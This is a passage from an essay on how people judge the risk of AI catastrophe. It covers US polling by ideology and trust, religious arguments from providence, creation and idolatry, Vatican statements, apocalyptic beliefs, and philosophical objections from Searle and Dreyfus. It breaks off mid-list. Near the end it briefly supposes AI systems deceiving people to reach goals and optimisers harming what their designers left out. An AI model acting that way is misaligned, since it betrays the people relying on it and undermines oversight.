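Ideology also predicts an individual's concern less well than a 17-point gap might suggest. In a group of 100 liberals and 100 conservatives matching YouGov's September figures, 61 liberals and 44 conservatives would be concerned. Guessing that every liberal is concerned and no conservative is would be right for 117 of the 200 people, or about 59%. Guessing that everyone is concerned would be right for 105, or about 53%, so knowing a person's ideology improves accuracy by six percentage points.

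### Age, sex, education and trust

Most of the data on these groups concern AI in general rather than extinction. In Pew's survey of 22–28 June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI (TechSpot, *Pew survey*). Young adults' concern has kept rising, which McClain and Park (2026) link to fear for jobs in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The young were also the most pessimistic group in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, where 47% of people under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30% of those 65 and over.

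The usual facts about a person are weak predictors of how much they fear AI. Women worry somewhat more than men, and education seems to matter little. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, tried to predict people's concern about AI from their personal characteristics, and its model explained 8% of the variation. Being a woman and being spiritual had modest effects, while political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

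Experience with AI has a less obvious relation to fear. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month said its effect would be negative, but only 29% of heavy users did. But when YouGov asked about extinction in 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. The two surveys are three years apart, and the frequent users of 2023 were an unusual group. Still, people who use AI constantly could well find it more helpful than others do and also more readily believe that it will one day be dangerous.

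Working in technology makes little difference to whether people are concerned. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults.

Trust in AI companies is low nearly everywhere. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year before. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Republicans were the most trusting political group. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of respondents thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power, though 71% also thought the companies wanted scientific and medical advances.

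People who distrust these companies mostly don't dismiss their leaders' warnings as salesmanship. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they say so as marketing. Distrust can make the warning more persuasive, since a danger is worse when the people in charge of it are untrustworthy.

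### Comparisons between countries

The best comparisons between countries also concern AI in general. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2021 study, led by Kelley, of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was the main reaction in the United States, Canada and Australia, while excitement was more common in India, Brazil and Nigeria. South Koreans stood out for seeing AI as useful.

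Such differences may not be due to national culture, because rich and poor countries also differ in many other ways, including what people stand to gain from a new technology. A later survey by Wang covered 20 countries and included standard measures of national culture. Brauner and colleagues report that personal characteristics still explained most of the differences in attitudes, with men, younger people and the better educated more positive about AI.

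Brauner and colleagues also compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China, each of whom rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71 possible AI futures. The German participants were more cautious overall, as the researchers had expected. Yet when they judged whether a scenario was good or bad, its perceived benefits counted about twice as much as its perceived risks (0.72 against 0.34 on a common scale). For the Chinese participants, the two counted almost equally (0.48 and 0.46). So the Germans' caution did not come from giving risk more weight. Both samples were tiny and made up of people who were easy to recruit, so the result is only a reason to doubt the cliché about cautious Germans. In another comparison, Sindermann and others found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than German participants but did not differ from them in their fears.

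### A test with worldview scales

Party and ideology are only stand-ins for worldview. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) measured worldview more directly, with questions about individualism and egalitarianism adapted from Kahan's. The study surveyed 3,524 US adults in April and May 2021, using quotas for age, gender, race and region. It also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech, nearly all of whom worked or had worked in computing or another technical field.

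Besides the two worldview scales, they measured risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", a general discomfort with new technology. Respondents then rated on five-point scales whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions, to the general public's answers. In the model, personal characteristics and values predict how much benefit people see in AI, and all three together predict what people want done with AI. To measure how much values mattered, the researchers refitted the model without the paths from values to attitudes. The table shows the share of the variation in each attitude that each version explains.

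| Attitude | Values switched off | Values included |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% |
| People should use AI | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| AI needs careful management | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Government should regulate AI | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Adding values to the model roughly doubled the variation it explained in perceived benefit, and slightly more than doubled it for management and regulation. Values added almost nothing to its predictions of views on whether people should use AI, because perceived benefit already predicted those well. These results are respectable for survey research, but the model still left unexplained roughly three quarters of the variation in perceived benefit and even more of the variation in support for regulation.

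Worldview proper probably accounts for only part of the gain, which comes from all four values together. One of the techno-skepticism statements is that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and agreeing with it already partly answers the questions about AI.

The directions also fit the theory badly. Individualists supported AI more than others did, as expected. But egalitarians, who are usually suspicious of new technologies, also tended to support AI more and see more benefit in it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that they may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies. Conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI but less keen on government regulation. If people fitted their beliefs about danger to the remedies they like, as in Kahan's global warming experiment, conservatives' lower support for regulation should have made them less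 hesitant about AI than liberals.

The Georgia Tech students were far more favourable to AI than the public, by 1.17 points out of five on whether people should use it. The study gives mixed support to the cynical explanation that they were protecting their future salaries. The students saw more social benefit than the public in self-driving cars and automated work, but slightly less in recommendation systems, which make a great deal of money for the technology industry. They also differed from the public on all four values, and those differences would partly predict enthusiasm for AI even without a financial motive. Their support for government regulation was almost identical to the public's.

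The survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it may not reflect current public opinion. Young people then saw more benefit in AI than older people did, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center has since found that they are the most pessimistic age group.

### Four groups in the Pew data

Rafe and colleagues took a different approach. They used answers that 5,255 US adults gave Pew in August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. Three more covered excitement, trust and regulation. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a method that looks for groups of people who answer alike, and settled on four:

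- Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%) were mostly "very concerned" about each problem.
- The Extreme Alarm group (29.1%) were mostly "extremely concerned" about all of them.
- Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) were mostly "somewhat concerned".
- The AI Ambivalent (10.6%) gave scattered answers and trusted AI the most.

The boundaries between the groups are partly a matter of judgement. Adding more groups kept improving the statistical fit, but the researchers stopped at four because dividing the sample into five would have produced a group with only 1.5% of the sample.

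They then tried to predict each person's group from ten facts, including age, gender, education, income, race, party and ideology. The model's pseudo-R² was 0.025, meaning these facts improved its fit by only 2.5% over a model that ignored them. Pseudo-R² normally runs lower than the ordinary share of variation explained, but 0.025 is still low. Men's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists were about twice women's. Education made no significant difference.

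The differences by party and ideology nearly cancel out. Compared with Democrats of the same ideology, Republicans had 1.2 times the odds of being in the Extreme Alarm group rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. But each step toward the conservative end of a five-point ideology scale multiplied those odds by 0.9. A Republican two steps to the right of a Democrat would therefore have 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.97 times the Democrat's odds. As late as August 2024, then, ordinary partisans hardly differed in how alarmed they were about AI.

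Rafe and colleagues nevertheless see support for Douglas and Wildavsky in another result. The people most alarmed about AI also tended to think that speeding, drunk driving and drivers distracted by phones were bigger problems where they lived. They argue that a shared worldview connects these fears.

This seems to get the theory backwards, since the theory says a worldview makes people selective about dangers. Someone who worries more about AI, phones, drunk drivers and speeding sounds like an anxious person, or someone who habitually picks the strongest answer on a questionnaire. The Pew survey had no worldview scale that could tell these explanations apart.

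None of the research cited here has measured how worldview relates to belief that AI could wipe out humanity. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured worldview but did not ask about catastrophe. The Pew questions that Rafe and colleagues analysed covered neither worldview nor extinction, and the polls on extinction report results by party or ideology rather than worldview.

### Why the gap has widened

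Cultural cognition fits parts of the trend in YouGov's polls. Liberals and conservatives started out with similar levels of worry about AI and moved apart as it became familiar. Liberals, who tend to be more egalitarian and less individualist, became the more worried group, as the theory would normally predict for a new industry.

Conservatives' concern about AI ending humanity has stayed at 44% or 45%, although the theory also predicted that they would become less concerned, as hierarchical individualists did in the nanotechnology experiment. Perhaps the warnings raised their concern while distrust of regulation lowered it, but an explanation that could fit any result is weak.

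Party cues, or signals from politicians about what their side thinks, explain the timing better than worldview does. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence had barely changed. In between, Donald Trump returned to the White House, promoted AI as a national priority and played down fears that it could end humanity. Worldviews are supposed to be settled preferences, so the two parties are unlikely to have swapped them in less than two years.

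Party cues on AI are not very clear, though. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted in late February and early March, 33% thought both parties were inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them (Washington Times, 2026). When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. If party cues are responsible, voters are probably reacting more to Trump than to anything their party has said about AI.

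Trust in government would produce much the same pattern even if everyone reasoned well. In May, two thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* adds that Democrats and independents shared this doubt while Republicans were divided. A dangerous technology is more dangerous under a government that won't control it, so a liberal who thinks the current administration won't control AI has a reason to be more worried than in 2023, even if nothing about AI has changed.

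News exposure is a weaker explanation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Even if the news had frightened everyone it reached, a nine-point difference in exposure could not create a 17-point gap in fear. But these figures measure only how much people have heard. Liberal and conservative outlets may well cover AI differently, in which case the content of the news could matter a good deal.

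Using AI doesn't explain much either. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans and 18% of very liberal ones used AI regularly. Familiarity might reassure a few more conservatives than liberals, but a ten-point difference is too small to account for most of the gap.

Party cues and trust in government therefore seem to explain the recent change better than worldview alone. Worldview may still have an effect through them, because in Kahan's account people take their beliefs about risk from those who share their values, and for many Americans that now includes party leaders. Polls that record only party and ideology cannot separate these explanations.

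A change of party in the White House would help show whether the gap in fear of AI comes from cues and trust or from worldview. If it comes from cues and trust, Democrats' fear should fall when a Democrat becomes president and Republicans' fear should rise, just as the parties switched places in their confidence in AI after 2024. If it comes from worldview, egalitarians should remain the more fearful side whoever is in office.

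## Religious grounds for doubt and for alarm

Religious believers disagree with one another about AI catastrophe. Some think God would never let a machine wipe out humanity. Others think that building a machine to rival the human mind is the kind of pride scripture warns against. The two sides often share a doctrine but disagree on other questions, such as how much harm God allows people to do.

### Three religious arguments against the claim

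Each of the main religious arguments against the claim of AI catastrophe combines a doctrine with a second premise, and the conclusion usually depends more on the second premise than on the doctrine.

| Argument | Doctrine | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providence | God governs history and has settled how it ends | The plan does not include machines ending humanity | AI will not end humanity |
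| Creation | Only God can create a mind | Only something with a mind could overpower humanity | AI will not overpower humanity |
| Idolatry | Treating a human-made object as a god is a sin | People who fear an all-powerful AI are treating it as a god | Believers should not fear AI in this way |

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published a clear version of the first argument in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019). Its signatories accepted the capability premise, that AI would far surpass many human abilities. But they believed that nothing people create could thwart God's plan or replace humanity as the bearers of God's image, so they did not fear the future.

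At most, the argument from providence rules out human extinction. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, so if God governs history, he evidently allows mass death. A Christian could be certain that humanity will survive until God ends the world and still expect AI to kill a billion people before then.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, makes a form of the second argument. It describes AI as "a pale reflection of humanity" because people design it and train it on human writing. The Catholic magazine Commonweal interprets the note as an attempt to temper both hopes and fears about AGI by insisting on a vast difference between God-given intelligence and any machine.

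But a large difference between humans and machines would not make machines safe. The bacterium that caused the Black Death had no mind. An AI system has to choose effective actions to be dangerous, and philosophers disagree about whether that takes a mind. Even if it does, the creation argument does not rule out people misusing AI.

The idolatry argument has a different weakness, because its conclusion is about how people should feel. Some people may well speak of a future superintelligence with religious reverence, but their reverence is not evidence of what the machine could do. The Vatican note also aims its warning mainly at people who turn to AI for meaning and companionship, rather than at people who fear it.

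### Religious arguments for alarm

In the book of Genesis, the people of Babel build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God confuses their language and scatters them. Believers can read the story as an argument that people who seek power without limits bring ruin on themselves. If the race to build superintelligence is a pursuit of that kind of power, they should expect it to end badly. The story is a better guide to the builders' motives than to how their machines will behave. A sceptic could also point out that God stops the tower before anyone finishes it.

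Idolatry can also be a reason for alarm. The psalms mock idols for having mouths that cannot speak. The Vatican note says that AI can speak, or at least seems to, which may make it more seductive than the old idols. It adds that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a similar idea in secular terms.

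The argument from human dignity starts from the belief that people have a worth and a moral responsibility that no machine shares. If so, some decisions must stay with people however well a machine would make them, and losing control is bad in itself. If an AI took over all government and ran everything kindly and efficiently, someone who cares only about welfare might be content, but a believer who accepts this argument would still call it a catastrophe, because humanity would have lost a responsibility that God gave it.

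Stewardship adds a duty to act. In Genesis, God puts people in charge of the earth, and a steward who hands the job to something he cannot supervise has failed. In 2025 the US evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez made a similar case in an open letter to President Trump. They wanted the country to develop AI tools quickly to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed building autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Many secular AI safety campaigners hold a position close to this one, and evangelicals usually support the president.

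Some campaigners hope that churches can help stop superintelligence altogether. In Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares superintelligence to human cloning. The Catholic Church and many other institutions condemned human cloning around 2000, and Jones argues that the resulting taboo has largely held for twenty years. The comparison is encouraging but too favorable, because cloning a person offers little money or military power, whereas governments and companies expect a great deal of both from AI.

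### How one doctrine can support either conclusion

People who believe in providence can disagree about whether to take precautions. In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, the medieval historian Matthew Gabriele suggests that Calvinists, who believe in predestination, may see little they can do about the end of the world. Catholics and Orthodox Christians have traditionally thought people have more influence. Some believed they could delay the end by supporting a divinely anointed king or joining a movement to make society more just.

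Gabriele offers this only as an initial thought, and Calvinists have a good reply. They hold that God works through human actions, so precautions may be part of his plan, and a Calvinist can look both ways before crossing the road without contradicting her faith.

In both Jewish and Muslim sources, trusting God is compatible with taking precautions. The Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, contains the principle that people should not rely on a miracle. In a well-known saying recorded by the ninth-century scholar al-Tirmidhi, a man asks Muhammad whether he should tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God. Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God. On this view, testing an AI system before releasing it shows no lack of faith.

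The belief that only God can make a true person can likewise support both doubt and alarm. In one Talmudic story, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. The creature's silence shows that it falls short of a human being. Later Jewish legends describe golems, clay servants that also cannot speak, and in some versions the golem grows too strong or runs wild. The storytellers evidently thought a creature could lack a human soul and still be dangerous.

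Buddhism has no creator who governs history, so the argument from providence does not apply. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argues in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics: A Buddhist Viewpoint* (2020) that ethical excellence must accompany technical excellence, and that AI should help to relieve suffering. A Buddhist could use that standard to condemn a reckless race to build AI or to welcome AI that cures disease. Many Hindu texts describe vast cycles of worlds ending and beginning again. That might make any one ending seem less final, but the same texts teach duties to other living beings, whom a deadly AI would harm.

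### What the Vatican has said about losing control

The Catholic Church has said more about AI than any other religious body, and its statements differ in emphasis. The Vatican's January 2025 note, *Antiqua et Nova*, acknowledged that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" that the technology might threaten the survival of whole regions or even humanity, and said the danger "demands serious attention". But that passage is about autonomous weapons, and the next paragraph calls misuse by malicious people the "more immediate and pressing concern". A little later, the note describes AGI as a hypothetical technology that excites some scientists and futurists.

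The Church's International Theological Commission went further in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a document on attempts to transcend human nature. In a passage that Compact quotes, it warned that AGI could have "profound consequences that risk escaping human control" if people weaken or abandon parts of their own intelligence. The warning concerns people giving up their abilities more than machines rebelling.

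Many people expected a strong statement on superintelligence when Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, in May 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) contrasts two biblical building projects. Babel represents a few people pursuing power and efficiency at the expense of human dignity, while the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls under Nehemiah represents many people working together for the common good. Leo asks for an international framework to curb the technological arms race and, at times, slower adoption of AI. He also rejects leaving lethal or irreversible decisions to machines.

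Two of Leo's points bear directly on the loss-of-control premise. He says that AI has no moral conscience, because it does not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for the consequences. He also doubts that aligning AI with human values is enough if a handful of companies choose the values, since an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still impose their vision on everyone else.

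Leo does not mention AGI, superintelligence or biological weapons. He writes mostly about what people do with AI, and hardly treats AI as something that could act against them. When he says that AI only imitates some functions of human intelligence, he is talking about embodiment, experience and wisdom. The encyclical therefore doesn't deny that machines could outperform people, though a reader could easily think it does.

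The encyclical disappointed critics who take AI catastrophe seriously. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) compares parts of it to an AI ethics paper from 2022 and criticizes Leo for proposing retraining as the remedy for lost jobs, since retraining would not help much if AI replaced most workers. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom is willing to forgive a good deal for the sake of an alliance against reckless companies, but he considers the encyclical's silence about misaligned superintelligence a serious flaw.

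Leo's silence has a reasonable defence. Popes write encyclicals to last for generations, and forecasts about technology age badly. One reader of Transformer added that nobody knows whether AI progress will level off, and that warnings which sound exaggerated could backfire. These are good reasons to avoid predictions, but Leo could have discussed existential risk without making any, as the Vatican had done sixteen months earlier.

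Leo has since spoken more directly. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, notes that he had talked about a pause long before September's wave of warnings. On 28 September, he told reporters on a flight home from France that people should take concerns about AI going rogue seriously, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). Dulle (2026), in *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, reports that he also said "we can't just sit back".

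A month later Leo, though his church teaches divine providence, wrote that AI's future was "not pre-determined" and depended on the people who develop, deploy and regulate it. He added that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. In *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, Silverman (2026) reports that Leo's main concern was to keep people responsible when they use AI for consequential decisions, and that he also urged governments to move toward banning autonomous weapons.

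### What Americans believe about the end of the world

Official teaching may have little to do with what ordinary believers think. The most detailed evidence comes from *End of world beliefs are common, diverse…* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026), based on surveys of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. The psychologists used six pilot studies with 2,079 participants to develop a questionnaire, then gave it to 1,409 US adults in a study with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

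Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet's questionnaire has 25 items and measures five separate beliefs. After participants completed it, the researchers randomly assigned each of them one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it.

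| Belief | What it measures | How people with higher scores responded |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action |
| Human cause | Whether human actions will bring it about | Saw risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Were less supportive of extreme action |
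| Personal control | How much influence the person has over it | Were more willing to accept drastic government and economic measures |
| Feeling about the end | Whether it will ultimately be good | Tolerated more risk and were more supportive of extreme action |

Nearly a third of the US sample believed the world would end in their lifetime, but this belief did not make them give up. Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that these believers "care deeply" about the future, but that their beliefs about the end shape how they want to respond.

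The last row of the table puzzled the researchers, since it seems odd to welcome the end of the world and also support drastic measures against global risks. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the patterns held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. One possible explanation is that the extreme actions included overthrowing the government, which someone who hopes for a better world after this one may be more willing than most to support.

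The other extreme actions were spending 10% of US economic output on the problem (roughly $3 trillion a year) and imposing martial law. A devout person could reject all three and still want companies to test their models properly. So the lower support among people who expect a divinely caused end is weak evidence about how they would view ordinary AI safety laws.

In this research, a person could score high on belief in both human and divine causes, for example by thinking that God will end the world because of human folly, or by means of it. Religious and nonreligious participants largely agreed that humans will play a part in the fate of the species. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), Muslims had the highest average scores on all five beliefs, while evangelicals scored highest among the Christian groups on closeness, divine cause and a positive view of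 the end. The nonreligious scored lowest on closeness and divine cause. For Muslims in particular, then, the two beliefs about causes would have opposite effects on support for action, and a person's religion alone is a poor guide to whether they would support it.

Apocalyptic beliefs were generally weaker among older people, but they were about as strong among older evangelicals as among younger ones, and seemed stronger among older Muslims. A pollster who compared young and old believers without separating them by religion would miss these differences.

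The results for technological risk are limited. With five risk categories, only about 280 of the 1,409 participants would have answered about technology. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives AI and disinformation as examples of risks in that category, so someone could rate technological risk as severe because of disinformation alone. The main findings combine all five categories and show how beliefs about the end of the world relate to global risks in general. Applying them to AI catastrophe assumes that these beliefs relate to AI in the same way as to the other risks.

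The findings also do not show that beliefs about the end of the world cause people's responses to risk. The researchers randomly assigned the risk that each participant read about, but they could not randomly assign beliefs. Responses to risk might instead shape beliefs, as when someone frightened by AI or climate change comes to think that humans will bring about the end of the world. An unmeasured trait might also produce both.

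StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate, leaving most of the variation in both unexplained.

*Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes mixed evidence of a link between beliefs about the end of the world and attitudes to climate change. In one study it cites, young evangelical students saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal rather than outright destruction. People who expect "the end of the world" may therefore expect quite different things.

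Many Americans who expect the end soon probably do not have a specifically Christian ending in mind. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 10% of US adults said that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Those expecting a different ending may include people worried about nuclear war, the climate or AI. The same survey found that 20% expected Jesus to return after world conditions had worsened to a low point, and 3% after they had improved to a high point. Someone in the 20% could easily see an AI disaster as a sign that his return is near. Billet's findings suggest that whether she would want to prevent the disaster depends on who she thinks is in charge.

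### Which religious premises evidence could change

No observation could refute the belief that God governs history, that only God creates souls, or that people bear God's image. A believer can thank providence if AI never causes a disaster, or conclude that God permitted one for reasons people do not understand. Because these beliefs fit either outcome, they cannot be used to predict which will happen. To forecast that AI will be safe, a believer needs a further premise, such as that God would not permit a large-scale disaster, and the history of plagues and wars counts against that premise.

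Researchers can more directly test the claim that a machine without a soul cannot make and carry out plans, by giving AI systems long tasks with obstacles and watching what they do. If a system plans well, and even deceives people to reach a goal, a believer can either decide that the machine has a mind after all and give up a doctrine, or decide that planning and deceiving do not require a mind. The second choice preserves the doctrine but gives her a new reason to worry about AI. Most believers would presumably choose it.

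Arguments with religious sceptics therefore go wrong when they attack the doctrine. Someone who tells a Southern Baptist that AI could defeat God's plan starts an argument about God and will probably lose it. A more useful question would be how much suffering God has allowed people to cause in the past, and whether AI might let them cause more. In Kahan's vaccine experiment, people were more easily persuaded by experts who seemed to share their values, which suggests that the question would also be better received from a pastor than from the head of an AI company.

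## Philosophical doubts that machines can have minds or goals

Some philosophers doubt the claim of AI catastrophe because they think that machines lack understanding, consciousness or bodily skill, and that no machine could overpower humanity without the quality it lacks. Their argument resembles the religious argument from creation but doesn't appeal to a soul.

Some of these arguments imply a limit on what machines can do. For example, the claim that no computer will ever hold a normal conversation would be false if a computer held one. Other arguments concern a machine's inner nature. No behaviour could refute the claim that a computer never understands a conversation, however well it talks. That claim may be true, but it is little help in predicting what the machine will do.

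| Argument | Premise it would defeat if sound | Does it imply a limit on behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers handle symbols without understanding them | Agency | No |
| Without consciousness there are no real goals | Agency | No |
| Intelligence depends on skills that nobody can write down as rules | Capability | Yes |
| Minds are too complex to model on a computer | Capability | Yes |
| A truly intelligent machine would question a harmful goal | Loss of control | Yes |

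### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, researchers at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) replied with a thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English. People pass in more Chinese symbols. He matches their shapes against the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about stories as well as a native speaker would, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he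 concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

The best-known objection is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer isn't decisive, because something can be true of a process inside a person without being true of the person. Other critics suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that some of the symbols would come from the camera and others would move the arms, but the man shuffling them wouldn't know that.

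Searle calls the brain a machine and allows that some other material might also produce understanding. In his view, the material's physical powers matter, and a program alone does not supply them.

If he is right, and if acting toward goals requires understanding, the agency premise is false. But his own example gives a reason to doubt that acting toward goals requires understanding. If the rules were good enough to answer questions as an expert chemist would, a criminal outside the room could use the answers to make a poison, whether or not anyone inside understood them.

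### Goals without feelings

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Searle applied this view directly to AI catastrophe. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes the main passage. Searle argued that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence must suppose that its malice is real, and that "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real". In his view, computers have no beliefs or desires, so they cannot set out on their own to destroy us. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human in sight, so his argument does not rule out misuse.

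The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI also quotes, replied that the worry is about "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not about consciousness. When a system optimises one thing, it will often push whatever its designers left out to an extreme. For example, a program that plans a factory's work to maximise output may select a plan that poisons the river if nobody included the river in the calculation, and this can happen without the program wanting to do harm.

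A chess program can pursue a goal without feeling anything. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström describes how such a program scores positions with a formula, plays many fast games against versions of itself, and adjusts the formula in ways that seem to win more often. It may then start moving both rooks to the same file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Häggström calls this a "z-desire", with "z" for zombie, because it guides the program's play as a desire would, and the human opponent loses even if the program feels nothing. By the same reasoning, a far more capable machine could have a z-desire to make paperclips and develop another to get rid of the people in its way.

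This reply defeats Searle's argument. The agency premise requires only that AI act effectively toward goals, and a chess program already does that on a chessboard.

Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a real chess program has no information about the world outside the game. It has a precise goal and a short list of legal moves, and its calculations don't include the possibility that its opponent could unplug it. The chess example is therefore evidence that goals don't require feelings, but not that machines can pursue goals effectively in the open world or that their goals will become dangerous.

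The reply also fails against someone who thinks competence requires consciousness. But that person is predicting that unconscious machines will fail at certain tasks, and should say which ones.

Consciousness does matter to how bad a catastrophe would be. If machines replaced humanity and could enjoy their existence, some people might think something valuable had survived. But if Searle is right about computers, nobody would be left to enjoy anything. His view is a reason to worry more about extinction, even though he offered it as reassurance.

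### Skills that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus was one of the first serious critics of AI research. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that programs lacked three human abilities: being dimly aware of things at the edge of attention, telling essential features from accidental ones, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that digital computers could manage only two of them. In his view, significant progress on the others would need a completely different kind of computer, and the only existing prototype was the human brain.

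Dreyfus (2007) explains the problem in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* with an example from Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT. Minsky hoped to give computers common sense by storing a few million facts, but a computer would also have to select the facts that mattered at a given moment. He proposed giving it descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that listed the relevant facts. But the computer would need another description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and so on without end.

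Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because experience changes how a situation looks to them. Someone who knows a city well sees where to turn without consulting a list of facts about it. He thought this kind of skill depends on having a body with needs and interests. If he was right that computers cannot acquire it, the capability premise is false.

Dreyfus was right to doubt the AI optimists of his time. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, a leading researcher had predicted that by 1967 a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Both happened about thirty years late. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) recalls Dreyfus's remark in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, which was true then but soon became false. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.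 A year earlier, a computer program had proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years.

Driving is a better test of embodied skill than chess or mathematics. Waymo runs a paid service with driverless cars in several US cities, and by its own analysis the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. But driverless cars in San Francisco have got in the way of fire crews responding to emergencies. Most human drivers would see at once that a fire engine mattered more than their planned route. Machines still have trouble judging what is relevant in unusual situations, but this has not kept them from driving through cities.

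Defenders of Dreyfus can fairly reply that he was attacking programs made of hand-written rules, while modern systems learn from examples, which is closer to how he thought people learn. But modern systems still run on digital computers, so his criticism of the old methods has held up better than his forecast that progress would require a different kind of machine.

### Are minds too complex to model?

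Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a much stronger claim. Landgrebe founded a German AI company and Smith is a philosopher. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, and that no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of even a crow. When the book came out, University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) summed up the forecast as "not by 2025, not ever". In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

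1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
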